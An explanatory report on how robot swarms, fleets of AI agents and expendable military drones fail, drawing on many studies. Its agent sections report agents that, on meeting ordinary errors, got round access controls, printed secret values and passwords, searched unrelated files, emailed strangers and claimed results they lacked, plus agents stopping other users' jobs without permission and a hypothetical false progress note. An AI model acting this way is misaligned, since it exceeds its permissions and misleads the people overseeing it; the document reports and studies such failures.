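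Repairs can also cause more robots to fail. Timmis and colleagues first had the nearest healthy robot recharge a drained one. With three or more drained robots, the swarm didn't reach the beacon, and some donors ran so low that they failed too. Sharing the job among three donors got the swarm closer to the beacon, but it still didn't arrive. They then designed a more elaborate method that isolates the failed robots before recharging them, modelled on how immune cells wall off an infection.

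### Sending robots home before they fail

Most of these methods react only after a robot fails. In *Anticipating Degradation*, O'Keeffe (2025) tested whether acting earlier is better. Many robots fail gradually, for example as dirt builds up on a motor, so there may be time to bring them in for maintenance before they fail.

O'Keeffe simulated swarms of 5, 10 and 20 robots that carried items from one end of a ten-metre arena to a base at the other. Some arenas were open, while in others the robots had to pass through three corridors. Some swarms had satellite-style positioning, and in others the robots had to stay within range of a chain of neighbours leading back to base. Every robot's motors and sensors wore out at random rates during the 15-minute runs.

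The predictive method sent a deteriorating robot back to base for maintenance or replacement. If the robot broke down on the way, it stayed there and was not replaced. The reactive method shut the robot down where it was and started a new one at the base. Both methods used the same fault detector, which compared each robot's recent speed, turning, power use and sensing range with those of the other robots.

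With this detector, swarms using the predictive method collected 64 to 209 percent more in most set-ups. They did clearly worse in only one, collecting 60 percent less when five robots relied on a chain of neighbours in the open arena. Five robots were too few to keep the chain going, and a fresh robot starting at the base could at least do some useful work before it got stuck.

These gains overstate the advantage of prediction, because the detector raised the alarm at about the right time for a robot to return home but too early for a shutdown. O'Keeffe also compared the predictive method with a reactive one that had perfect detection and the best possible timing. Apart from the same five-robot case, the predictive method then ranged from 16 percent worse to 50 percent better, and the two were usually within a few percent of each other. This second comparison favors the reactive method,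 because the predictive method still had to use the imperfect detector. Together, the results suggest that sending robots home early saves them and sacrifices little of the swarm's performance.

The reactive method did badly partly because shut-down robots got in the way. They blocked the corridors, sometimes completely. Even in the open arena they formed clusters, because working robots spent longer steering around a shut-down robot and so were more likely to break down beside it. Each replacement could become another obstacle, so an endless supply of spares gradually filled the arena with broken robots.

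### Robots that send false readings

A robot can also mislead the others while moving normally. Engineers call such a robot Byzantine, whether the cause is a fault or an attack. *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, 2023) describes a test with 24 physical robots on a floor of black and white tiles. The robots had to agree on the share of white tiles, which was 25 percent, but up to nine of them always reported zero.

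If the swarm averaged all 24 reports, nine false zeros would lower the estimate to about 16 percent. Strobel and colleagues required the robots to spend digital tokens on each report. A program that the robots ran jointly, so that none could tamper with it, rewarded reports close to the swarm's current estimate and rejected outliers. Robots that kept sending zeros ran out of tokens and lost their influence.

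With nine false reporters, or 37.5 percent of the swarm, the typical error stayed below 2.2 percentage points. The experiment included at most nine false reporters, so it doesn't show how many would make the defence fail. The swarm took longer to agree when more robots sent false readings. In one simulated run, two accurate robots lost much of their influence because their first few readings happened to be poor.

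Some of the same researchers later found ways to beat the defence. In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) simulated swarms that new robots could join. When half of the original robots reported zero, the estimate fell so far that the program rejected newcomers' correct readings. Less extreme false reports also worked, because the program accepted any reading within 10 percentage points of the current average. A robot could report 9 points below the average, wait for it to fall, and do the same again.

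Zakir and colleagues replaced the fixed rule with a vote. Each robot privately lists the robots it suspects, and the swarm expels any robot that appears on at least half the lists. A newcomer must submit a set number of valid readings before it can vote, and requiring ten worked much better than requiring one. In the harshest test, the researchers added two false reporters for every robot the swarm expelled, and false reporters at one point made up as much as 80 percent of the swarm. Requiring ten readings brought their share below a third by the end, though only after the researchers had stopped adding more, and the swarm still expelled some accurate robots by mistake. When one reading was enough, the false reporters gained votes almost at once and expelled the accurate robots. The evidence comes mostly from simulations, with a few runs on real robots.

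### What carries over to software agents

AI agents don't physically drag each other back, and we can't use the 33-robot limit to estimate how many of them an operator can run. Many agents also do separate jobs. If 1,000 copies each summarise a different document, one that gets stuck delays only its own summary. The swarm results are more relevant when agents wait for each other, share files or build on each other's work.

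In such a team, an agent that stops usually does little harm, provided that it stops cleanly. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes software for a fleet of 96 robots that learn from a shared pool of experience. When a robot's control program crashes, the system shuts down what remains of it and starts a new one. The unfinished recording is lost with the old program, and the new program discards any commands meant for the old one. One robot that lost a sensor connection was working again 13 minutes later, and the other robots kept working in the meantime.

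Without such precautions, a crashed agent can block other agents, like a wreck in a corridor. Suppose ten agents are repairing a company's billing program, and one crashes after locking the payment file so that no other agent can edit it. The operator can start a replacement in seconds, but it will get stuck at the same lock. The lock should expire by itself, or the operator's system should release it when the agent stops.

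A faulty agent that keeps running can do more damage than one that stops. It might hold the payment file for hours while it keeps retrying the same failed repair and sending regular progress messages. A heartbeat would not detect this, so the operator needs to check whether the agent is getting anything done. The agent could also write in the team's shared notes that it has fixed the currency conversion when it hasn't, and the other nine may build on the mistake.

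Operators of software agents have a large advantage over owners of robot swarms because they can usually shut an agent down from outside. Shutting it down turns a partial failure into a complete one, the kind the beacon swarm handled best. But a shutdown doesn't undo what the agent has already written, so someone still has to find and correct the false note.

Voting out the bad agent is probably less reliable in software than it was in Strobel's swarm. The 15 accurate robots in that swarm took readings with separate sensors, whereas copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a filter for outliers may discard the only right answer. Comparing the company's bills with the published tax rates would catch an error even if all ten agents agreed on it.

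## Experiments with many copies of a language model

Voting among copies has let a small, cheap model complete a task of more than a million steps, which a single copy would almost certainly have got wrong, but it can't correct a mistake that most copies share. Experiments since 2025 have made it fairly clear which tasks can be done this way.

### Many tries and a checker

Some problems come with a checker, a reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones, such as a set of tests for a computer program. A model can then attempt the problem many times, and only one attempt has to be right. Suppose a model gets a problem right 30 percent of the time and gives the same wrong answer 50 percent of the time. Ten independent attempts will include at least one right answer 97 percent of the time, and the checker will identify it even if the wrong answer appears more often.

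If the operator has no checker and takes the most common answer, they choose the tempting wrong answer more often as the number of copies grows, and almost always with 1,000 copies.

A vote can pick the right answer even when most copies are wrong, as long as they make different mistakes. If 30 percent of the copies gave the right answer and the rest were spread evenly over ten wrong answers, each wrong answer would get about 7 percent of the votes and the right answer would win.

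*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that 15 different models mostly made the same errors. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, so a perfect checker choosing among the models' answers could have reached that score. Copies of a single model would probably agree even more often than these models did.

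The checker has to be very accurate when single attempts rarely succeed. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and the checker accepts every right answer but also 1 percent of the wrong ones, then out of 100,000 attempts it accepts, on average, 100 right answers and 999 wrong ones. Only about one accepted answer in eleven is right, and running more attempts doesn't improve that ratio.

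Often the only available checker is another AI model, and AI models can be poor at finding mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which the best model located only 11 percent of the errors in records of agents' work.

### A million steps without an error

The best-known success of voting among copies is reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), which used the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 1,048,575 moves.

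In earlier tests, leading models could usually solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with five or six disks, but with more disks their success rate fell to zero. A model that gets one move in 1,000 wrong has practically no chance of making a million right moves in a row.

Meyerson and colleagues gave each copy a single move to make. The copy received the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. It had no record of any moves before the previous one, so it couldn't get confused by a long history.

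Several copies then voted on each move. The system kept asking new copies until one answer was three votes ahead of every other answer. If each copy is right with chance *p*, and the winner needs a lead of *k* votes, then:

chance that the vote picks the right move = *p*^*k* ÷ (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*)

This formula assumes that all the wrong votes go to the same wrong move, which is the worst case. For copies that are right 999 times in 1,000, it gives:

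| Lead needed | Chance of a wrong move at one step | Chance of finishing the puzzle without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 votes | 1 in 1 million | 35% |
| 3 votes | 1 in 1 billion | 99.9% |

Each vote added to the required lead makes a wrong move about 1,000 times less likely, so a much longer task needs only a slightly larger lead. The total cost therefore grows only slightly faster than the number of steps.

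The voting depends on splitting the task into single moves. If each copy made 1,000 moves at a time and got 1 percent of them wrong, the copies would almost never return the same sequence, so there would be hardly any matching votes to count. By the cost formula of Meyerson and colleagues, working in pieces that large would cost more than 10,000 times as much as working one move at a time.

The system also discarded any answer that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for shorter ones. Long answers were rare, so discarding them barely changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of steps where the first two copies were both wrong, which can lead a vote to the wrong answer.

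Before the full run, the researchers tested several models on a sample of the moves and estimated what each would cost for the whole puzzle. They chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. More accurate models would have needed fewer votes, but their higher cost per vote would have made the total higher. In two trial runs on 10,000 random steps, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same step wrong both times.

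The full run solved the puzzle without a single wrong move. Most steps needed only a few votes, though one took 18 rounds.

Several features of the puzzle made it suitable for this approach:

- **A known method.** Every copy had the winning strategy in its instructions and only had to carry it out.
- **Small, separate steps.** The researchers knew in advance how to split the task, and a copy needed only the current position and the previous move to continue.
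- **Answers that a computer can compare.** Two copies either gave exactly the same move or they didn't. Two repairs to a billing program can differ in every line and both be right.
- **No step that most copies got wrong.** The right move was always more likely than any particular wrong one, and copies seldom repeated each other's mistakes.
- **Harmless mistakes.** The vote took place before the move, so a wrong answer cost only the computing time. If an agent deletes a customer database as its proposed next step, the other copies can't outvote it afterwards.

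Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary computer program can solve the Towers of Hanoi, but say they wanted to test how well models carry out long tasks. They have started letting the copies themselves work out how to split a task, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers.

### A much shorter puzzle that defeats voting

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried almost the same method on another puzzle, Checkers Jumping. Two groups of coloured pieces start at opposite ends of a row and must swap places by sliding and jumping. The copies again had the winning strategy, made one move each, and voted until one answer was three votes ahead.

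OpenAI's o4-mini failed with more than 11 pieces on each side. A game with 12 on each side takes only 168 moves, about one six-thousandth as many as the 20-disk puzzle.

The errors were concentrated in a few hard steps. On the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini was wrong at most 8 percent of the time on any step. In Checkers Jumping, it got most steps right almost every time, but with 12 or more pieces a side it was wrong more than half the time on a few steps. If 40 percent of copies choose the right move and the rest all choose the same wrong one, a vote that requires a lead of three picks the right move only 23 percent of the time. Requiring a lead of ten reduces that to less than 2 percent.

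Pushkin and Abbé improved the results by having copies look ahead. If the first answers at a step disagree, new copies plan eight moves from the current position and from the one before it, and the system takes its votes from those plans. A wrong move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the copy a chance to correct it. With this method, o4-mini could solve puzzles with 13 pieces a side.

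The system can still accept a wrong move, because it doesn't look ahead if the first answers all agree. With 12 pieces a side, it collects 12 first answers. If copies make the same mistake 95 percent of the time at some step, all 12 will agree on the wrong move more than half the time.

The hard steps varied a lot from model to model, so a vote among different models might do better on this puzzle than a vote among copies of one model.

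The length of a task is therefore a poor guide to whether copies can finish it, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also concludes. When an agent works through a long task in one run, each mistake also makes the next more likely. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that the reliability of such agents falls faster with task length than it would if errors were independent. The copies in the million-step run avoided this problem by starting afresh at every move.

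### How often different models make the same mistake

If copies of one model share their mistakes, an operator might use several different models instead. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how different the available models are. They compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions and counted how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong.

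When two models on Helm, a Stanford University leaderboard with 71 models, both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time. Random wrong choices would match a third of the time. On a leaderboard of 349 models hosted by the AI company Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, wrong answers matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random wrong choices.

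Two models from the same company made the same mistakes more often than two from different companies, by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2 points on HELM. Accuracy made a bigger difference on HELM, where a model better than roughly five in six of the others matched other models' mistakes about 5 points more often than an average model did. This may be partly because the questions that good models miss are the most misleading ones or have a mistake in the answer key.

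These shared errors also make AI models worse at checking each other's answers. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading other models' answers overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts mistakes it would also have made.

In another simulation, 20 firms ranked the same job applicants and each interviewed the top quarter. If the firms had ranked people at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen AI model, about 20 percent got none. If all the firms had used the same ranking, 75 percent would have got none. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so not all of the rejections were mistakes, but applying to more firms would have helped applicants much less than they might expect.

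Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often every model in a group fails on the same problem, using 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. Neither a vote among these models nor a system that picks one of them for each problem could have scored above 94.8 percent.

A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted that all 67 would fail on only about 2 percent of the problems. Seventeen problems is a small sample, so the true rate could plausibly be from 3 to 8 percent, but even 3 percent is above the prediction. The question format also matters, because some model will often guess right when there are only a few options. When Chen removed the options from a set of graduate-level science questions, all the models failed on the same 12.7 percent of them.

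### Does it help to use several companies' models?

Ross, So and colleagues (2026) also found in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* that better models behave more alike, but they found no clear effect of whether the models came from the same company. They had seven models decide how much of a stock to buy or sell in 64 scenarios. They then estimated how strongly each model reacted to the gap between the stock's price and its true value, subtracted that reaction from the model's trades, and compared what remained across models.

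The remaining behaviour was more similar between more capable models. Averaging over any number of these models would remove at most about half of the variance in this behaviour, so by the effective-number formula they are equivalent to at most about two independent traders.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to about the effect of a shared company. Kim and colleagues had about 60,000 pairs of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, enough to detect a difference of a few percentage points. Ross and colleagues had 21 pairs, and in only about three of them could both models have come from the same company, so they could easily have missed an effect of that size. The effect wasn't statistically significant in Kim and colleagues' smallest data set either, in which 20 models rated job applicants.

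They also measured different things. Models that pick the same wrong option have made the same mistake, but models with similar leftover trades may be reacting sensibly to something other than the price gap, such as a recent trend. Ross and colleagues also averaged five answers from each model in every scenario, which removes much of the random variation between runs, so the models look more alike than single copies would.

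Chen found that errors were slightly more correlated between models from the same company than between models from different companies. On a mix of subjects, the correlation was 0.53 within a company's family of models and 0.46 between families. On a harder test, it was 0.40 within families and 0.38 between them. An operator who switches from one company's models to models from several companies can probably expect somewhat fewer shared errors, but nothing close to independent failures.

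### When every copy reads the same thing

Copies can also fail together because they all receive the same information. Ross and colleagues simulated a stock market in which AI traders gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. When the information was accurate, the price followed the stock's true value more closely as the share of AI traders grew.

The researchers then gave every AI trader the same eight comments in each round, all claiming that the stated value of the stock was 25 to 30 percent too high. In markets with only AI traders, the pricing error rose to five to seven times that of a market with only random traders. Each market used a single model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a mixture of models would have resisted better, though all the traders in a mixture would still have read the same false comments.

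Even correct information can cause trouble if all the copies respond to it in the same way. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave nine copies of a model one job each to send to one of two servers. The larger server could handle six jobs and the smaller one two, so eight of the nine jobs could finish. All nine copies learned that the larger server, which had been down, was working again.

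With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, all nine copies chose the larger server every time. Six jobs finished, three failed, and the smaller server stood idle. Each copy's choice was reasonable, but all nine had identical instructions and could not see what the others were doing.

The researchers then added an unexplained number to each copy's instructions. Groups finished an average of 7.25 jobs when their copies had different numbers, but only 5.12 when all the copies had the same number. This was fewer than with no number, because the whole group sometimes reacted to the shared number by crowding onto the smaller server.

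Giving copies different numbers also helped Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 kept sending every job to the larger server. Varying the instructions takes so little effort that it seems worth trying in any large fleet, though it can't correct an error that a model makes regardless of the number it receives.

### When safety is nobody's job

A team of copies can behave less safely than one copy working alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine on two programming tasks. All the agents in a team ran the same Claude model. One agent, the manager, divided the work among eight coders, who could not message each other.

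In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. The researchers made sure that no program could do both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating 27 of them, the minimum needed to reach 95 percent, and discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between saving patients and staying within the budget.

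The other task was to write a program that recommends news articles. The program was supposed to avoid misinformation and attract many views, but most of the popular articles were misinformation.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for the two weakest models. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. An operator therefore can't tell from tests of a single copy how a team of copies will behave, and a team's good result on one task may not carry over to another.

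Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. They had an AI model read the record of each sepsis run and check whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it missed sick patients, and tried to fix it. All three happened less often in teams, even though a team had nine agents who could have done them.

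Across the models, the single agent's program caught 24 points more sepsis cases on average. The gap fell to 4 points once the researchers adjusted for testing, noticing and fixing. This is a statistical association, and the model that labelled the runs had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

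The agents' restraint may not be a flaw. Developers train agents to stick to their assignments, and an agent that rewrote other agents' work whenever it disagreed could also cause harm. But no agent looks after the whole program if each one works only on its own part.

Several obvious remedies didn't work reliably. A group chat helped two of the models somewhat with the sepsis program. Having agents review each other's work did little, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system.

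Putting one coder in charge of safety, with permission to change any file, worked better. The most reliable remedy also had the manager write a safety specification before dividing the work. On the sepsis task, this combination brought teams back to about the level of a single agent. On the news task, it closed most of the gap, except with Claude Opus 4.6, where teams still did 8 points worse than a single agent.

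The specification seems to have worked differently from the safety lead. It hardly changed how often agents tested the program or noticed harm, but it made them more cautious in their own part of the work.

The researchers also had teams write consulting proposals, some of them for ethically dubious clients, such as one that wanted to evade sanctions. Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent did, but adding an independent ethics lead made the teams' proposals more ethical than the single agent's. The gap between teams and single agents was smaller for most other models. All the models in these tests came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may behave differently.

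### One agent for each person

The agents in those teams all had the same employer. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied teams in which each agent served a different person and the people had to share something scarce. It compared these teams with a single coordinator that served everyone, using 77 scenarios in four settings.

In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a coordinator achieved 64 percent of the best possible result, while agents achieved 30 percent when they could message each other and 7 percent when they couldn't.

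Many agents did nothing, especially in large teams. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66 percent of the agents in teams of four took action, compared with 10 percent in teams of sixteen. The larger teams therefore had fewer active agents on average, about 1.6 compared with 2.6. The scenarios also differed between team sizes, so size may not be the only reason for the gap.

Agents running OpenAI's GPT models or Alibaba's Qwen were too active, stopping or shrinking other people's jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a team-wide score can hide harm to some of the team's users.

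The remedies depended on the setting. In the shared-budget setting, Claude teams did better when an extra agent led them. A lead instructed to rank jobs by value helped teams of four and eight beat the coordinator.

In another setting, agents at a fully booked clinic had to find same-day appointments for urgent patients and rebook the patients they displaced. Agents often offered a later date or other care instead. Clearer rules raised the success rate of Claude Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the 84.3 percent of a coordinator that apparently worked without those rules. Under the original rules, Opus 5 teams did better when their agents couldn't message each other.

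Having a leader made almost no difference when agents placed group orders and bookings. One person in each group had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the final order, but in a third to a half of cases the agent hadn't read it before checking out.

The researchers reran failed runs of Opus 5. Without any changes, the reruns met the request 46 percent of the time. This rose to just 47 percent when only a leader could check out, but to 73 percent when the agent could not check out until it had read all its messages. An operator has to know why a team fails before choosing a remedy, since having a leader does little to fix failures caused by unread messages.

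Paliskara and colleagues cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as a case where agents with a shared goal caused serious harm. In their own tests, the agents had competing goals, and the most common problems were milder.

### Unsafe reactions to ordinary errors

An agent working alone may also overstep its limits when it meets an obstacle. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple tasks, such as summarising a file or analysing data from a web page. They then introduced an everyday fault, such as a missing file, a denied permission or a page that no longer existed, without trying to attack or trick the agents.

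In 1,244 of the 1,920 runs with such a fault (65 percent), the agent did at least one thing that the researchers rated a medium or severe safety problem. Agents searched through unrelated files, got around access controls, emailed strangers and reported results they didn't have. They disclosed only half of these actions to the user. The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in four agent programs, and every combination they tried had some unsafe runs.

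One agent lacked permission to read a file that contained a secret value. It searched the computer, found it could act as an administrator, and printed all the system's settings. These included the secret value and the researchers' password for OpenAI's service.

Another agent looked on a researcher's website for a text file that didn't exist. It guessed other web addresses, found the researcher's account on a code-sharing site, and read every text file there. One file held test questions for AI safety research, including requests for help making a biological weapon. OpenAI blocked the account that was running the agent, and the matter eventually reached campus security.

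The 65 percent figure depends on the mix of faults. More than half of the faulty runs with GPT-5, the model tested most, involved a missing web page, which often led to unsafe behaviour. A missing software package or an incomplete web page led to only ten unsafe actions in 144 runs. Some agents also had full access to their computers, though Jha and colleagues argue that many people use them this way. An AI model did the labelling, and human experts agreed with its categories 96.5 percent of the time in a sample.

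Many of these agents kept going instead of stopping cleanly, and restarting them would not help while the fault remained. If each attempt independently has a 65 percent chance of producing an unsafe action, three attempts have a 96 percent chance of producing at least one.

Each agent in these tests worked separately, but a large fleet could encounter the same fault at once. If a website went down while 1,000 copies were using it, and they reacted as the agents did in the tests, about 650 would do something unsafe at around the same time.

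Runs with unsafe actions tended to take more steps than other runs with the same kinds of fault. Jha and colleagues therefore suggest stopping an agent once it has taken many more steps than its task should need. This would also end some runs in which the agent was about to find a harmless way around the problem, but that loss is small when copies are cheap to run.

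## Loss records of aircraft treated as expendable

Researchers decide which robots fail in a laboratory, and wartime commanders partly choose their own loss rate, because they can send aircraft to more dangerous places when they are willing to lose them. The US Air Force did this with cheap reconnaissance drones over Vietnam, and in 2026 it did much the same over Iran with an expensive drone.

### Lightning Bugs over North Vietnam

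The Lightning Bug began as a small jet-powered target for testing American missiles. The Air Force added cameras and a stronger engine and flew it over North Vietnam from 1964. A converted cargo plane released the drone, which followed a programmed route past its targets, and a helicopter retrieved it. Each drone cost about $200,000, according to Pacific Air Forces' *Buffalo Hunter 1970-1972* (1973), an official history of the later flights.

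Hush-Kit's *Drone War Vietnam* (2021) reports that a typical Lightning Bug flew three missions, but one nicknamed Tom Cat flew 68. The drone alone cost about $67,000 per mission when it flew three, compared with less than $3,000 per mission for Tom Cat.

Luck can't explain a gap that large, because if every mission had carried a one in three chance of loss, practically no drone would have survived to fly 68. At a loss rate of 1 in 20, about 3 in 100 would have. The danger must have varied widely between models, routes and years, so an average over the whole war would be a poor guide to the risk of any one flight.

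The danger to the drones varied greatly. The United States halted its bombing of North Vietnam from late December 1965 to the end of January 1966 but continued reconnaissance flights. In that period the Air Force lost 16 Lightning Bugs in 24 missions, according to Trench Art's *American Drones ‘Shot Down’ Enemy Fighters Over North Vietnam*. The historian Bill Wagner blamed the bombing halt, because air strikes had confused the defenders and given the drones some cover. Although the drones were cheap, Strategic Air Command, which ran the flights, urgently asked the manufacturer for a decoy drone to draw fire away from the ones with cameras.

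Counting the drones that returned would overstate how often missions succeeded, because a drone could also return without pictures of its target. The low-altitude model's navigation drifted by about 3 percent of the distance flown, so after 100 nautical miles it had only an even chance of being within 3 miles of its planned position. At 500 feet, it had to pass within about a mile of the target to photograph it. Controllers in the cargo plane could correct the course by radio, but Pacific Air Forces call this only a partial remedy.

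*Air Force UAVs* (2010), Thomas Ehrhard's history published by the Mitchell Institute, describes a failed attempt to build a drone that was more likely to survive. The high-altitude Lightning Bug had proved vulnerable to missiles, so the government ordered a sophisticated replacement called Compass Arrow. The contractor bid $35 million for the development programme and planned to build 100 aircraft. The government ended up with 20, at a total cost of $250 million, or $12.5 million each. None ever flew an operational mission, partly because Soviet air defences had improved during the delays.

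### Reapers over Iran

The MQ-9 Reaper is a large propeller drone that is used for long surveillance flights and can fire missiles. It costs $30 million to $50 million, depending on its sensors and weapons. The Predator, the older drone that Pentagon testers called attritable, cost about a tenth as much.

The United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026 and sent Reapers to patrol around the Strait of Hormuz. Reapers are fairly easy to hit because they fly slowly and often low. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, lists 81 American aircraft lost or damaged, including 45 Reapers. That is the best official count, but the Reaper figure comes from an August newspaper report that cited three unnamed officials and gave 45 as a minimum.

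The Philadelphia Inquirer published that report as *U.S. military has lost roughly 25% of its Reaper drones* (2026). The military had about 185 Reapers before the war, 165 in the Air Force and 20 in the Marine Corps. The Marines had lost none, so all 45 lost aircraft were the Air Force's, about 27 percent of its Reapers. Replacing them would cost $1.35 billion at $30 million each, or $2.25 billion at $50 million each.

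In May, with about 135 Reapers left, the Air Force was still keeping up all 56 of its round-the-clock patrols, a general told the Senate, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force MQ-9 fleet drops to 135 aircraft after Iran combat losses* (2026). Each patrol needs several aircraft taking turns, and the Air Force had gone from about 2.9 Reapers per patrol to 2.4. The losses were reducing the number of spare aircraft before they reduced the number of patrols, so the patrol count gave little warning of how close the fleet was to falling short.

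By September, the Air Force still had plenty of Reapers but was "going through them at a rate that is concerning to us", according to Lt. Gen. Christopher Niemi, its chief modernization officer (DefenseScoop, *Air Force moves to accelerate effort to replace MQ-9 Reaper*, 2026).

The Air Force was using the Reaper as though it were expendable, but the aircraft was too expensive and too hard to replace for that. General Atomics has stopped making it, and restarting the production line would take two to three years, according to *Heavy losses of MQ-9 Reaper to factor in future plans* (Stassis, 2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *To Replace Lost MQ-9s, USAF Eyes Next-Gen Reaper* reports that the company could supply fewer than ten more from its remaining stock and parts. The Air Force could also bring some retired Reapers out of storage.

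From the start of the war to mid-August, the Air Force lost a Reaper about every four days. At that rate, the remaining 120 or so would be gone in about 15 months, before a reopened factory delivered any replacements. This is only a rough estimate, because the fighting has been intermittent since April.

### A successor at a third of the price

The planned replacement is the Massed Modular Aircraft. The Air Force wants at least 180 of them at about $10 million each, and will accept worse performance and a lower chance of survival to get that price. It may also buy aircraft with shorter service lives instead of paying to maintain them for decades. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office running the competition, called reliance on small numbers of aircraft costing over $30 million "unsustainable" against cheap air defences, according to Defense Daily's *DIU And Air Force Collaborating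 On MQ-9A Follow-On*.

The $10 million doesn't include sensors or weapons. If those add another $10 million, the new drone will cost two-thirds as much as the cheapest Reaper, and the Air Force could lose it 1.5 times as often before the losses cost more than they do now. If they add $20 million, the new drone saves nothing. The designers are also giving up some survivability, so the drone could well be a worse bargain than its price suggests, unless the Air Force leaves the best sensors off the riskiest flights.

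Production speed may matter more than price. The original plan was to have 20 drones operational by the 2031 fiscal year, enough to replace about two and a half months of losses at the Reaper's rate. The Secretary of the Air Force has since ordered officials to speed up the programme. Niemi told reporters in September that he couldn't buy one of the drones today, according to Breaking Defense.

### Ukraine, and losing many drones to one jammer

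The drones in Ukraine are much smaller, and armies there use them more like ammunition. Giordano and Bitterman report that armies routinely use more than 10,000 small battlefield drones a month in heavy fighting, including first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through a video link. They also report that production capacity is growing towards hundreds of thousands a month, so current use is probably far above 10,000.

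The number of drones used up doesn't measure failure, because a drone that destroys its target is used up too. Hit rates are more informative. The rates for Russia's Shahed drones ranged from 5 to 50 percent in different attacks, but they don't separate the drones that defenders shot down from those that lost their way or broke down. The Reaper count doesn't separate these causes either. Another official told the reporters that some of the 45 crashed after their operators lost the communications link. The official didn't say how many, and either enemy jamming or faulty equipment could have broken the link.

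The remedy for a loss depends on its cause. Better assembly helps if bad wiring brings the drones down, while decoys or a safer route may help against gunfire. Buying more drones helps with either if the failures are mostly independent, but it helps much less against jamming.

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that drones use for commands or video, so every drone in range that relies on those frequencies can lose its link at the same time. Suppose an army sends ten identical drones at one target, and each has a 30 percent chance of hitting it. If they fail independently, the chance of at least one hit is 97 percent. Now suppose a jammer is on half the time and stops all ten drones when it is on, and each drone has a 60 percent chance of a hit when the jammer is off. The average drone still hits 30 percent of the time, but the chance of at least one hit falls to 50 percent, and a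 hundred more drones would hardly raise it.

Splitting the ten between two frequency bands would raise the chance to 74 percent if the enemy jammed each band independently half the time. A jammer that covers both bands would cancel the gain.

Drones can also operate without a radio link. Some in Ukraine trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers can't affect. The Lightning Bug carried its own compass, autopilot and speed-measuring radar, so if it had lost its radio link in mid-flight, it would probably have flown a less accurate course rather than crashed. Modern drones can use software to steer themselves after losing contact, but the whole fleet then depends on that software working correctly.

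### What the price leaves out

Giordano and Bitterman object to judging attritability by unit price because price leaves out most of the consequences of losing an aircraft. Their article, *Addressing and Amending "Attritability" of Unmanned Vehicular Systems*, lists the difficulty of replacing lost aircraft, the technology an enemy can recover from a wreck, and the temptation to use force more readily when no pilot is at risk.

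The Reaper losses strongly support the first objection. Even if Congress approved the $1.35 billion tomorrow, 45 new Reapers would not arrive for years. A cheaper drone with a closed production line would have the same problem.

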